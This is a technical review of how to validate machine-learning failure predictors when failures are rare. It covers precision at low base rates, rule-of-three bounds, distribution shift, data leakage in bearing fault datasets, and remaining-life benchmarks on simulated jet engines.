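# Validating machine learning failure predictors when the failures that matter are rare

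## Why few failures make failure predictors hard to test

A failure predictor is a machine learning model that uses data from a machine, such as vibration, temperature or error counts, to warn of trouble before the machine stops. Engineers use these warnings for predictive maintenance, which aims to service a machine only when its condition calls for it. The older approaches are corrective maintenance, which means repairing a machine after it breaks down, and preventive maintenance, which means replacing parts on a fixed schedule whether or not they need it. The value of predictive maintenance depends on whether the warnings are right. Testing them requires examples of failures, and the failures an operator most wants to avoid often have the fewest recorded examples. Developers who test AI systems for rare catastrophic behaviour face the same shortage.

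### Three jobs, and where the labels come from

A failure predictor may detect that a fault is developing, identify the fault (a worn bearing rather than a blocked filter, for example), or estimate the part's remaining useful life, which is the operating time or number of cycles left before it fails. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) classifies detection and identification as diagnostics and remaining-life estimation as prognostics. Developers can also turn the remaining-life question into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a machine will fail within the next 30 days. The yes-or-no version is easy to score, but it is still harder to answer than whether the machine is behaving oddly now. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) distinguishes anomaly detection,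 which concerns the present, from fault forecasting, which concerns a future window, so a tester must also check how much warning a forecast gives.

All three jobs need a labelled history. Sensors record their readings automatically, but people supply most of the record of what failed and when. Poland and colleagues worked with 72 machines in nine factories over two years. They accepted an event as a failure only if at least two of three sources supported it (operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records), and sent unclear cases to experts. They then labelled each moment by whether a confirmed failure followed within 7, 14 or 30 days. Even this careful scheme produces a wrong label whenever nobody logged a repair.

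Ordinary maintenance records are messier than that. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to sort 16,316 work orders from 280 wind turbines. In 24.5% of them, the technicians' notes led the model to change the recorded type of maintenance, often because a "corrective" job looked like an inspection, a reset or routine servicing. In 21%, the failure mode (how the part had failed) remained unresolved. The first author checked 800 records and approved about 87% of the maintenance types and 78% of the failure-mode outcomes, so the new labels also contain errors.

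Work orders record interventions, which are not always failures. When a technician replaces a part early, the log gains an entry, but even better sorting cannot reveal when the part would have failed. Statisticians call this censoring. Two wrong labels can change a score by 20 percentage points when there are only ten failures, but they barely change it when there are thousands.

### What an alarm is worth

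Three rates describe a yes-or-no predictor. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real failures it flags in time. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. It depends on the other two rates and on the base rate, the share of machines that fail in the period.

Suppose 0.1% of a fleet of 10,000 machines fail in a given month, and a predictor has a seemingly good detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%.

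| | Fails this month | Stays healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The predictor finds 9 of the 10 failures. It also raises about 100 false alarms, because 1% of a very large healthy group is still a lot of machines. Precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8%, and a mechanic who follows up every alarm opens twelve machines for each fault. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With base rate p, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F:

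precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is nearly useless here. A predictor that never raises an alarm finds no failures, but it is right about all 9,990 healthy machines and so scores 99.9%. The real predictor scores lower, at 99.0%, because of its 100 false alarms.

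On benchmark data also, a predictor that misses nearly all failures can have higher accuracy than one that catches most of them. In *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance*, Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas (2026) compared models on AI4I, a synthetic set of 10,000 observations, about 3.4% of which are failures. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes had 93.9% accuracy but caught only about 2% of the failures. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, caught 83% of the failures with 82.0% accuracy.

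Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5; *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof. Because each comparison pairs one faulty case with one healthy case, AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing predictors across fleets, but a poor guide to the workload a predictor creates. One of the neural networks that Dale Luche and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.96. When they set its threshold to catch 90% of failures, it raised 306 true alarms and 1,196 false ones, a precision of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 12.4%. In the fleet of 10,000, where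 failures are far rarer than in AI4I, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 9 true alarms and about 1,240 false ones a month, a precision below 1%.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends the precision-recall curve for data with few failures, because a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) grants that this curve may be closer to what an operator cares about, but argues that the area under it is not automatically the better score when failures are rare. That seems right, because the area depends on the base rate of the test set. If failures make up 3% of the test set but 0.1% of the fleet, the area does not show how well the predictor would do on the fleet. Counts of failures caught, failures missed, and false alarms per month at the threshold the operator will use are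 harder to misread, provided the tester calculates them for the fleet's base rate.

### How little a clean test proves

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate. One month of data from the fleet of 10,000 machines includes 9,990 healthy machines for measuring false alarms, but only ten failures for measuring detection.

Suppose the predictor catches every failure in the test. Let m be its true miss rate, the share of failures that it would fail to flag in the long run. If n failures occur independently, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which a perfect score would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

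m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failures in the test, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A predictor that detects 30 out of 30 failures could still have a miss rate of about 9.5%. Its true miss rate may well be lower, or even zero, but a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish a perfect predictor from one that misses one failure in eleven.

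The 3/n shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, came from outside engineering. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where the upper limit on the risk of a side effect is 3/n if none of the n patients in a trial suffers it. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, cite a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. The last row of the table comes from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which derives the exact bound for software that reads financial documents and finds that a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 needs about 2,995 error-free cases. Such software can process that many documents quickly,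 but the fleet of 10,000 machines, at ten failures a month, would need 25 years to collect that many failures. A fleet of 100 machines would collect only 30 in the same time. Similar arithmetic limits claims that rest on failure-free operating hours.

The upper bound on the miss rate is higher still when a predictor misses some failures. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) tested a predictor on ten simulated refrigerators with 59 failures between them. Once adapted to each refrigerator, the model caught 54 of the failures, a detection rate of 91.5%. With 5 misses in 59, the same kind of binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 17%. Even that figure favors the predictor, because the calculation treats 59 failures on ten machines as independent.

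In these formulas, n is the number of distinct failures. This is easy to forget because developers usually cut sensor records into overlapping windows and count the windows. Poland and colleagues fed their model 30-day windows, each starting one hour after the last, so successive windows shared 719 of their 720 hours. With a 30-day horizon, a single failure can turn up to 720 consecutive windows into positive examples, so thirty failures could yield 21,600. A tester who put 21,600 into the rule of three would report a miss rate below 0.014%, although thirty failures can only support a bound of 9.5%. Poland and colleagues state that they do not treat such windows as independent replications. They also kept all the windows from any one machine on the same side of the training-test split, which guards against data leakage.

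Benamirouche and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring events. Each failure counts once, and it counts as detected only if the alarm stays on continuously from the first warning until the failure. Each continuous false alarm also counts once, however long it lasts. Deciding whether failures are independent still takes judgement, because six bearings that fail from one bad batch, or six pumps that overheat in the same cooling outage, are closer to one independent failure than to six.

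### Four ways in which use can differ from the test

The bound on the miss rate also assumes that the failures in the test are a representative sample of future failures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) follows a standard taxonomy that separates changes in the inputs, the base rate, and the link between input and label, and puts other changes in a residual category. For machines, a failure mode that nobody has recorded before deserves to be named as a separate case.

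The most familiar kind of shift is a change in inputs, as when a machine runs faster, carries more load or stands in a hotter room, or when the operator moves the predictor to a different machine. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, measured the effect on seven tasks built from public datasets. When they split the recordings at random, every model scored near-perfect accuracy on five of the seven. They then held out one whole group at a time, such as one load setting or one device. Accuracy dropped most on an electromechanical axis, a motor-driven slide whose wear the models had to grade in five stages from a microphone recording. On a device absent from training, it fell almost to the level of guessing. Goodarzi and colleagues say they cannot tell how large a shift each held-out group represents. A different device may also change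 how wear sounds, so this shift may involve more than changed inputs.

Sometimes a detector that raises too many false alarms on newer data only needs recalibrating. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector of cyberattacks, rather than faults, at a water-treatment testbed. A model built on 2015 data raised three or four alarms an hour on data from 2017, too many for a real plant. Recalibrating it against the newer baseline reduced the false alarms to a manageable level.

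A change in the base rate affects how many machines fail but not the signals each machine gives. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 ages and monthly failures rise from 0.1% to 1%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the predictor now produces 90 true alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision increases from 8% to 48%. Developers often create the opposite shift themselves. Dale Luche and colleagues added synthetic failures to one network's training data until the two classes were equal in size, and the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed failure frequencies grew from 0.010 to 0.042. When the new base rate is known, developers can use Bayes' theorem to correct the predictions by multiplying the predicted odds of failure by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A score of 50% from a model trained on equal classes becomes 0.1% in a fleet where one machine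 in 1,000 fails.

A predictor is harder to repair when the link between signal and fault changes, so that the same reading means something different. The literature calls this concept shift or concept drift. Poland and colleagues note that a change of material, lubricant or operating conditions can shift sensor readings without any mechanical failure; after a change of lubricant, a bearing temperature that used to signal trouble may be normal. In data centres, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) lists software updates, hardware updates and new workloads among the causes that degrade failure prediction models. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) adds ageing equipment and degrading sensors. At the water-treatment testbed, the study attributes a further loss of performance to a change in the plant's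 configuration. Recalibration and retraining then kept false alarms low, but the models caught only 2 of 6 attacks, so a detector that raises few alarms can easily be mistaken for one that works. The direct way to detect a changed link is to track the predictor's error rate, but this requires knowing which machines failed, so monitoring is limited by the same shortage of failures as the original test.

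The last kind is a failure mode never seen before. Malyi and colleagues describe two designs for the pitch systems that turn wind turbine blades. Hydraulic systems have pumps, valves and cylinders, while electrical systems have motors, inverters, chargers and backup batteries. A predictor trained only on turbines with hydraulic pitch has no example of a failing backup battery. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) formally defines the task as one where the test set contains fault types absent from training, and the model must reject them as unknown instead of assigning them to a known category.

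### Why reweighting cannot reach a new failure mode

For the other three kinds of shift, testers can use a standard method called importance weighting. It reuses old test cases, weighting each one by how frequent such cases are in the new conditions divided by how frequent they are in the old data. With some labelled cases from the new conditions to estimate the weights, the method can in principle handle even a changed link.

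Suppose the old test data contain equal numbers of bearing faults and gear faults, and the predictor misses 5% of the bearing faults and 40% of the gear faults. Its overall miss rate is 22.5%. In the new fleet, 90% of faults are in bearings and 10% in gears. The tester can weight bearing cases by 1.8 and gear cases by 0.2 to get the correct miss rate for the new fleet, 8.5%, without waiting for new failures.

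Now suppose a fifth of the new fleet's faults are electrical, a type absent from the old data, and bearings and gears share the rest in the same proportion as before. The weight for an electrical fault would be 0.2 divided by zero, and there is no old case to apply it to. Summing over the old cases gives a miss rate of 6.8%, which looks like an improvement. The true miss rate is 6.8% plus one fifth of the miss rate on electrical faults, so it could be anywhere from 6.8% to 26.8%, and the old data cannot narrow that range.

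Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved in general that the reweighted error equals the true error if the old data cover every kind of case that occurs in use. If some kinds are missing, the reweighted error is too low for every possible classifier. This second result assumes a measure of error that is always above zero. With a simple count of misses, the two errors could be equal, but only if the predictor happened to catch every case of the missing kinds. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the same obstacle in different terms. For readings outside the range of the old data, those data do not define the link between reading and label, so there is nothing to estimate. Fang and colleagues' remedy requires a small sample from the new conditions that includes the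 missing kinds of case, and a tester has no such sample when the failure mode has never occurred.

As long as conditions stay the same, the old data can at least limit how common an unseen failure mode is likely to be. Colombi and colleagues start from a simple extension of the rule of three. If machines can fail in M different ways and the tester has n independent machine histories, the bound on the frequency of the most common unseen mode is about ln(M/0.05)/n. One possible mode gives the familiar 3/n, and twenty give 6/n. They prove that if the list of possible modes has no end, no useful bound computed from the sample size alone can hold in every case. They offer bounds that also use the pattern of modes already seen, under a mild assumption about how common the modes are in total. All of these bounds limit how common a new mode is, but they don't measure the predictor's chance of catching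 it.

A tester can leave a known failure mode out of the training data and check whether the predictor still flags it. The resulting score only measures performance on that mode. Applying it to a fault that nobody has recorded requires an argument from the physics of the machine, for instance that any damage in the drive train will add vibration at the housing.

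## Bearing test rigs and scores inflated by shared parts

A test can also mislead when the model was trained on data from the same parts. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in rolling bearings, which carry a turning shaft on balls or rollers. Papers on bearing fault diagnosis routinely report accuracies above 99%. Data leakage inflates many of these scores, meaning that the training and test data share information that the predictor will not have in use. In these papers, the leakage usually occurs because both sets include measurements from the same bearings.

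### Many recordings from few bearings

A ball bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring, balls between them and a cage that keeps the balls apart. Damage to any of these changes the vibration picked up by a nearby sensor. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested fault detectors on four public datasets and based most of their argument on three of them.

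The best-known bearing dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, engineers made small pits in bearings with electrical discharges, put the bearings back into a test motor and recorded the vibration at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. There is one faulty bearing for each combination of fault type, fault size and position in the motor. All the healthy recordings come from a single pair of bearings, as Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) point out in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*.

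Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* page lists 32 bearings: 6 undamaged, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with real damage from accelerated lifetime tests. Each bearing has 80 four-second recordings, 20 under each of four operating conditions. Vieira and colleagues left out the bearings with artificial damage and three with combined faults. The University of Ottawa's dataset has 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types, all run at the same load and speed. Each bearing has three recordings, one when healthy, one with a weak fault and one with a strong fault.

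The table shows how many bearings and recordings Vieira and colleagues used. The last column applies the exact formula behind the rule of three to a hypothetical predictor that detects every faulty bearing, where n is the number of faulty bearings.

| Dataset | Distinct bearings | Bearings with a fault | Recordings | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 20 | 18 | 144 | 15% |
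| Paderborn | 17 | 11 | 1,360 | 24% |
| Ottawa | 20 | 20 | 60 | 14% |

Counting all 80 recordings of each damaged Paderborn bearing as separate failures would lower the bound from 24% to 0.3%. Healthy bearings are also scarce, with two in CWRU and six in Paderborn.

### What a model can memorise

Small differences in manufacture and mounting give each bearing its own vibration signature. In the CWRU and Paderborn data, each bearing also has only one label, so a model that recognises the bearing can predict the label correctly without learning anything general about faults.

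How much a bearing's signature helps the model in the test depends on how the researchers divide the recordings. The most lenient split cuts each recording into short segments and puts some in training and some in the test. The model can then match anything that stayed constant during those few seconds, including background noise. A split by repetition keeps each recording whole, but the test still has the same bearings at the same load and speed. A split by operating condition holds out one load or speed, which changes the signal but not the bearings. Only a split by bearing makes the signature useless, because no bearing is in both training and the test. The general term is a unit-wise split, where the unit may be a bearing, an engine or a whole machine.

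Vieira and colleagues illustrate the danger with a synthetic example for which they could calculate the best possible score. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Every sample has three fault features, which average 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. It also has 48 identity features, one per bearing, and a bearing's own identity feature averages 8. All the features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is therefore much easier to tell which bearing a sample came from than whether that bearing is faulty, but recognizing known bearings doesn't help diagnose a new one.

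For a new bearing, the best rule is to average the three fault features and report a fault if the result is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging three features cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold lies 1.3 standard deviations from each mean. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best achievable accuracy is

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) = 90.3%

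On new samples from the training bearings, a logistic regression scored above this ceiling, which it could do only by memorising the bearings. This leaked test also ranked the logistic regression above a small decision tree, although the tree did better on new bearings whenever training included at least four bearings.

### One trained model, several test sets

Earlier studies found large drops in accuracy on real data. Rosa and colleagues cite work on the CWRU data by Hendriks and colleagues, who got 95% accuracy when they split the data by load and 53% when they split it by fault size, so that no faulty bearing was in both the training and test sets. But holding out bearings for testing also leaves fewer to train on, so the model may simply be worse.

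Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by training each model once and changing only the test recordings. They trained a neural network on the raw vibration signal and calculated an AUROC (50% is chance) for each fault type. The table shows the averages.

| What the test recordings share with the training recordings | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bearings | 63% | 54% | 87% |
| The bearings, at another operating condition or fault severity | 100% | 87% | 90% |
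| The bearings and the operating condition | not tested | 99% | not tested |
| The recording itself, but a later part of it | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The models within a column are the same, so the number of training bearings cannot explain the differences. At Paderborn, the model scored about 12 points lower on a new operating condition than on a new repetition, and about 44 points lower on a new bearing, which was close to chance.

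The CWRU gap is harder to interpret. Each model trained on just three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, an outer-ring and a ball fault, all of the same size. Because the dataset has only one drive-end bearing for each fault type and size, a new bearing always comes with a new fault size. Part of the drop from 100% to 63% may therefore come from the unfamiliar fault size, which is a real weakness but not leakage. Vieira and colleagues also found separate evidence of memorisation. In one model, the features with the most weight took similar values for the same bearing at all four loads, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same inner-ring or outer-ring fault.

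Sharing bearings between the training and test sets raised scores by only about 3 points in the Ottawa data. One likely reason is that the dataset includes healthy recordings of every bearing, so recognising a bearing is not enough to tell whether it is faulty. The leakage was also milder, since Vieira and colleagues replaced only some of the strong-fault recordings in the test set with recordings from training bearings.

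Leakage can also hide which input works best. Each time a ball passes over a pit in a damaged ring, it produces a burst of vibration, and the envelope spectrum shows how often these bursts repeat. On new Paderborn bearings, the network scored 77% with the envelope spectrum and 54% with the raw signal. On later parts of the training recordings, it scored 99% or more with either, so a researcher who split the data by segment would see no reason to prefer the envelope spectrum.

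These averages are rough. Across 20 different splits of the Paderborn bearings, the scores behind the 54% average had a standard deviation of 18 points, because the score depends heavily on which few bearings end up in the test set. The original Paderborn paper and a few later ones apparently split by bearing and still reported strong results (98.3% accuracy in the original), but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

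In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) asked an AI agent to implement three published methods with reported Paderborn accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%. With one whole bearing per class held out, the methods reached 58% to 67%, and all three misclassified the held-out inner-ring fault as an outer-ring fault. Chen and colleagues followed the papers' descriptions but could not obtain the original splits, so they cannot be certain why the accuracies differ.

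### Why a new load is not a new bearing

Vieira and colleagues also examined how 18 papers from 2025 split their data. Eight split it at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its method. None reported a split by bearing. Every paper reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, but earlier reviews that Vieira and colleagues cite found much the same. One judged that 40 of 41 studies using CWRU had designs open to this kind of bias.

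The nine splits by condition are the more worrying group, because the people who chose them had thought about the problem. Holding out a load doesn't test distribution shift if the same bearings appear in both the training and test data, because the model can score well by recognising the bearings. In a factory, the equivalent would be predicting a fault that an engineer had already diagnosed in the same bearing and added to the training data, when the prediction would no longer be needed.

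A study can easily fix one kind of leakage and leave the other. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of their method had put overlapping pieces of the same CWRU recording into training and test. They switched to holding out one load at a time, called the new protocol "leakage-free" and reported 100% accuracy on three of the four loads and 92% on the other. But they used one fault size and four classes, so each fault class consists of a single bearing recorded at four loads, and that bearing is in both training and test. The change of load is also mild, since they report that the motor's speed varies by only about 4% between no load and the highest load.

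They applied the same method to a dataset from Jiangnan University, with speeds from 600 to 1,000 revolutions per minute. Accuracy on a held-out speed was between 25% and 41%, although always answering "healthy" would have scored 50%. A low score on a split by condition is therefore a good reason not to deploy a predictor, but a high score is little evidence of how it would do on a new bearing.

Some recent papers are more careful. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) describes its CWRU results as tests of changed operating conditions, not of independent bearings. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) holds out both bearings and an operating condition in the Paderborn data. It uses 15 bearings in five rounds, each testing the model on one unseen bearing per class. This is a real test of distribution shift, although five bearings per class is still very few.

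### More bearings or more recordings

If models memorise individual bearings, training them on more bearings should help. Vieira and colleagues tested this on the Ottawa data by training models on one to four of the five bearings for each fault type. They adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every model processed about the same number of samples. The AUROC on unseen bearings still rose with the number of training bearings, and they saw the same trend in their other datasets.

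This control is imperfect because, in the Ottawa data, fewer bearings also means fewer distinct recordings, which the network then sees more often. A comparison between datasets helps. Vieira and colleagues trained on 880 recordings from 11 bearings at Paderborn, and their best model reached an AUROC of 80% on new bearings. With 36 recordings from 12 bearings at Ottawa, their best model reached 93%. The datasets differ in other ways, most obviously in that Ottawa includes each bearing in three states of health, but the Paderborn model scored lower despite having 24 times as many recordings. For anyone planning a test rig, the money is probably better spent on another bearing than on more recordings of the bearings already in it.

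A dataset with few bearings may also favour simpler models. On CWRU, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest AUROC at 85%, compared with 75% for the best neural network. The random forest used standard vibration measurements, such as signal strength at the frequencies where faults should show up.

### From AUROC to alarms

The random forest had an AUROC of 85% on unseen bearings, but when Vieira and colleagues set its threshold to catch 90% of inner-ring faults, its false-alarm rate was 27%. If 10 of 10,000 bearings had the fault (0.1%), it would raise about 2,700 false alarms and 9 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 300 would be real. The table repeats this calculation for several detectors, all set to catch 90% of the faults they target.

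| Dataset and model | Fault | False-alarm rate | Alarms for each real fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, random forest | Inner ring | 27% | 300 |
| CWRU, random forest | Outer ring | 42% | 460 |
| Paderborn, neural network | Inner ring | 24% | 270 |
| Paderborn, neural network | Outer ring | 60% | 670 |
| Ottawa, neural network | Inner ring | 6.5% | 70 |
| Ottawa, neural network | Cage | 46% | 510 |

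Even the best of these would send a mechanic to about 70 bearings for every fault.

These figures hold only if healthy bearings set off alarms as often as the test's negative cases did, and some of those cases were damaged bearings. Vieira and colleagues treat each fault type as a separate yes-or-no question, so the negatives for an inner-ring fault include bearings with other faults. In each CWRU test, 16 of the 28 negative recordings came from bearings with a damaged outer ring or ball. An alarm on one of those identifies the wrong fault but still sends the mechanic to a damaged bearing. The other 12 recordings came from a single healthy bearing. Since the overall alarm rate on negatives was 27%, the rate on healthy recordings could be anything from zero to 63%. Separating the two groups would narrow that range, but the test would still include only one healthy bearing.

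### Shortcuts that survive a unit-wise split

Splitting the data by unit removes what a model can learn about individual units, but not quirks that all the units share because of how the data were collected. Chen and colleagues found an example in a dataset of air-handling units, the machines that circulate air through large buildings. The experimenters had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict the fault. Holding out a whole unit did not expose this, because the held-out unit followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less, on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 100 means no errors.

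*When Labels Are Scarce* warns that in the Ottawa bearing data, the fault type is correlated with the bearing's manufacturer and with the load, even when the data are split by bearing. A model could therefore do well by recognising the manufacturer rather than the fault.

A working factory may have no record of which bearing was in which machine. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor in that case, since each sensor usually sits next to one bearing. Sensors also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so holding out a group of nearby sensors is safer. If the operator plans to use the predictor on new machines, the test should hold out whole machines.

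### Overlapping windows and divided engines

Leakage takes a slightly different form when the data follow a machine until it fails. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses three such sources: NASA's IMS bearing data, a hydraulic test rig and C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet engines. Adjacent windows can overlap in 29 of their 30 rows, so randomly assigning windows to training and test sets leaves almost every test window with a near-copy in the training set.

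Shamim and colleagues measured the effect on the IMS data only. When they assigned windows at random, their neural network had an accuracy of 99.9%. They then cut the record into blocks of about 90 rows, put each block entirely into training, validation or test, and made windows only within blocks. Mean accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three classes, and individual training runs scored between 20% and 60%.

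This low score is partly due to the data. Nobody had measured the wear on the bearings, so Shamim and colleagues labelled each row by how far through the record it came. All the rows also come from a single run on one rig. The blocks prevent the model from reusing the labels of neighbouring rows, but the model still isn't tested on another bearing.

The C-MAPSS data come from 100 separate engines, so they could have been split by engine, but the block method does not keep each engine on one side of the split. Shamim and colleagues cut the 20,631 rows, sorted by engine and then by time, into 137 blocks of about 150 rows and assigned the blocks at random. An engine has 206 rows on average, so its record usually extends over two or three blocks, which can end up on different sides. Some windows also seem to contain rows from two engines, because the reported total of 16,521 windows is exactly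 what results from sliding a window through every block without stopping at the boundaries between engines.

Shamim and colleagues are right that no row appears in both training and test, but that is a weaker guarantee than keeping the engines separate. Their model classified an engine's condition with 84% accuracy, and it is hard to tell how much the shared engines helped. Unlike recognising a CWRU bearing, recognising an engine does not reveal its class, because every engine passes through all the classes on its way to failure. A model trained on other parts of an engine's life may still have learned how that engine wears, which is information it would not have about a new one.

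## Simulated jet engines as a benchmark for remaining life

Researchers can work around the shortage of failed parts by simulating failures. A computer can run hundreds of simulated engines to failure and record exactly when each one fails. The best-known data of this kind come from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), NASA's software model of a large turbofan, the type of jet engine that powers most airliners. Researchers have used these data since 2008 to test predictors of remaining useful life (RUL).

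### How a simulated engine fails

*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) describes the simulation method. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear. The simulation reduces the air flow and efficiency of the affected section at an exponential rate, so the damage grows slowly at first and then accelerates. The rate is random up to a limit, which gives the engines different lifetimes. For each flight, or cycle, the data contain 21 noisy sensor readings and three operating settings. The software tracks how far the engine is from several operating limits. The smallest of these margins is the engine's health index, and the engine counts as failed when the index reaches zero.

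The main data come in four subsets.

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 249 | 248 |

In FD001 the high-pressure compressor wears out, and FD003 adds wear in the fan. In the subsets with six operating conditions, settings such as altitude vary between flights, which greatly changes the sensor readings whether or not the engine is worn.

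### One prediction per engine, and a cap of 125 cycles

The training records run until failure. The test records stop at a random earlier point, and the predictor has to estimate how many cycles were left. NASA supplies the true answer for the last recorded cycle, so most studies score one prediction per engine. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) scores predictions throughout each test record, since the answers for earlier cycles are easy to work out by counting backwards. This gives many more predictions from the same number of engines.

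Early in an engine's life, the sensors show little sign of wear. Researchers therefore usually cap the RUL labels at 125 cycles. If an engine fails at cycle T, its label at cycle t is

min(125, T − t)

so engines with 130 and 200 cycles left have the same label. This makes training easier, but it puts some correct answers out of reach. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, counted 57 of the 259 test engines in FD002 and 67 of the 248 in FD004 with more than 125 cycles left. A capped predictor will underestimate every one of them.

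The cap can matter more than the method under study. Adeel used the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, to measure the benefit of normalising sensor readings separately for each operating condition. Normalisation lowered one model's RMSE on FD002 from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles, and raising the cap to 150 lowered it further, to 26.1. Some studies also cap the test answers, which removes part of the error without improving the predictor.

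### Real flights, simulated faults

N-CMAPSS, which followed in 2021, feeds flight profiles recorded on real aircraft into the engine model. It covers whole flights, including climb, cruise and descent, and an engine's wear depends on how it has flown. The faults are still simulated. Each subset contains millions of readings but has far fewer engines than before. The popular subset DS02 has only nine, three of them for testing.

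Each engine has so much data that researchers have to decide what to keep. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) compared the choices made in 15 earlier studies. Eight used only DS02. One kept every reading, and another kept one in 1,000. Eleven did not report whether they capped RUL, and two that did used caps of 65 and 120 cycles. One study's inputs included the health parameters that the simulator uses to impose damage, which an airline could at best estimate for a real engine.

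Cheng and Miao then set a protocol that uses only the cruise phase, and varied parts of it. On cruise data, the neural networks TSMixer and TCN had average RMSEs of 3.46 and 3.89 cycles, respectively. On whole flights, TCN was slightly better, with 2.95 compared with TSMixer's 3.00. The cap had a larger effect. Moving from the loosest caps they tried (33 to 52 cycles, depending on the subset) to the tightest (25 to 38) lowered TSMixer's average RMSE from about 4.6 to 3.0, at least partly because a lower cap leaves a narrower range of possible answers.

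All these errors are somewhat optimistic because Cheng and Miao recorded the lowest test error each training run reached at any point. An operator has no test answers to help decide when to stop training.

### Early and late errors

RMSE treats early and late predictions alike, but an overestimate of RUL can leave an engine in service for too long. C-MAPSS studies therefore often report an asymmetric score as well. Let d be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL. Each engine adds

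exp(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d < 0)

exp(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is late (d ≥ 0)

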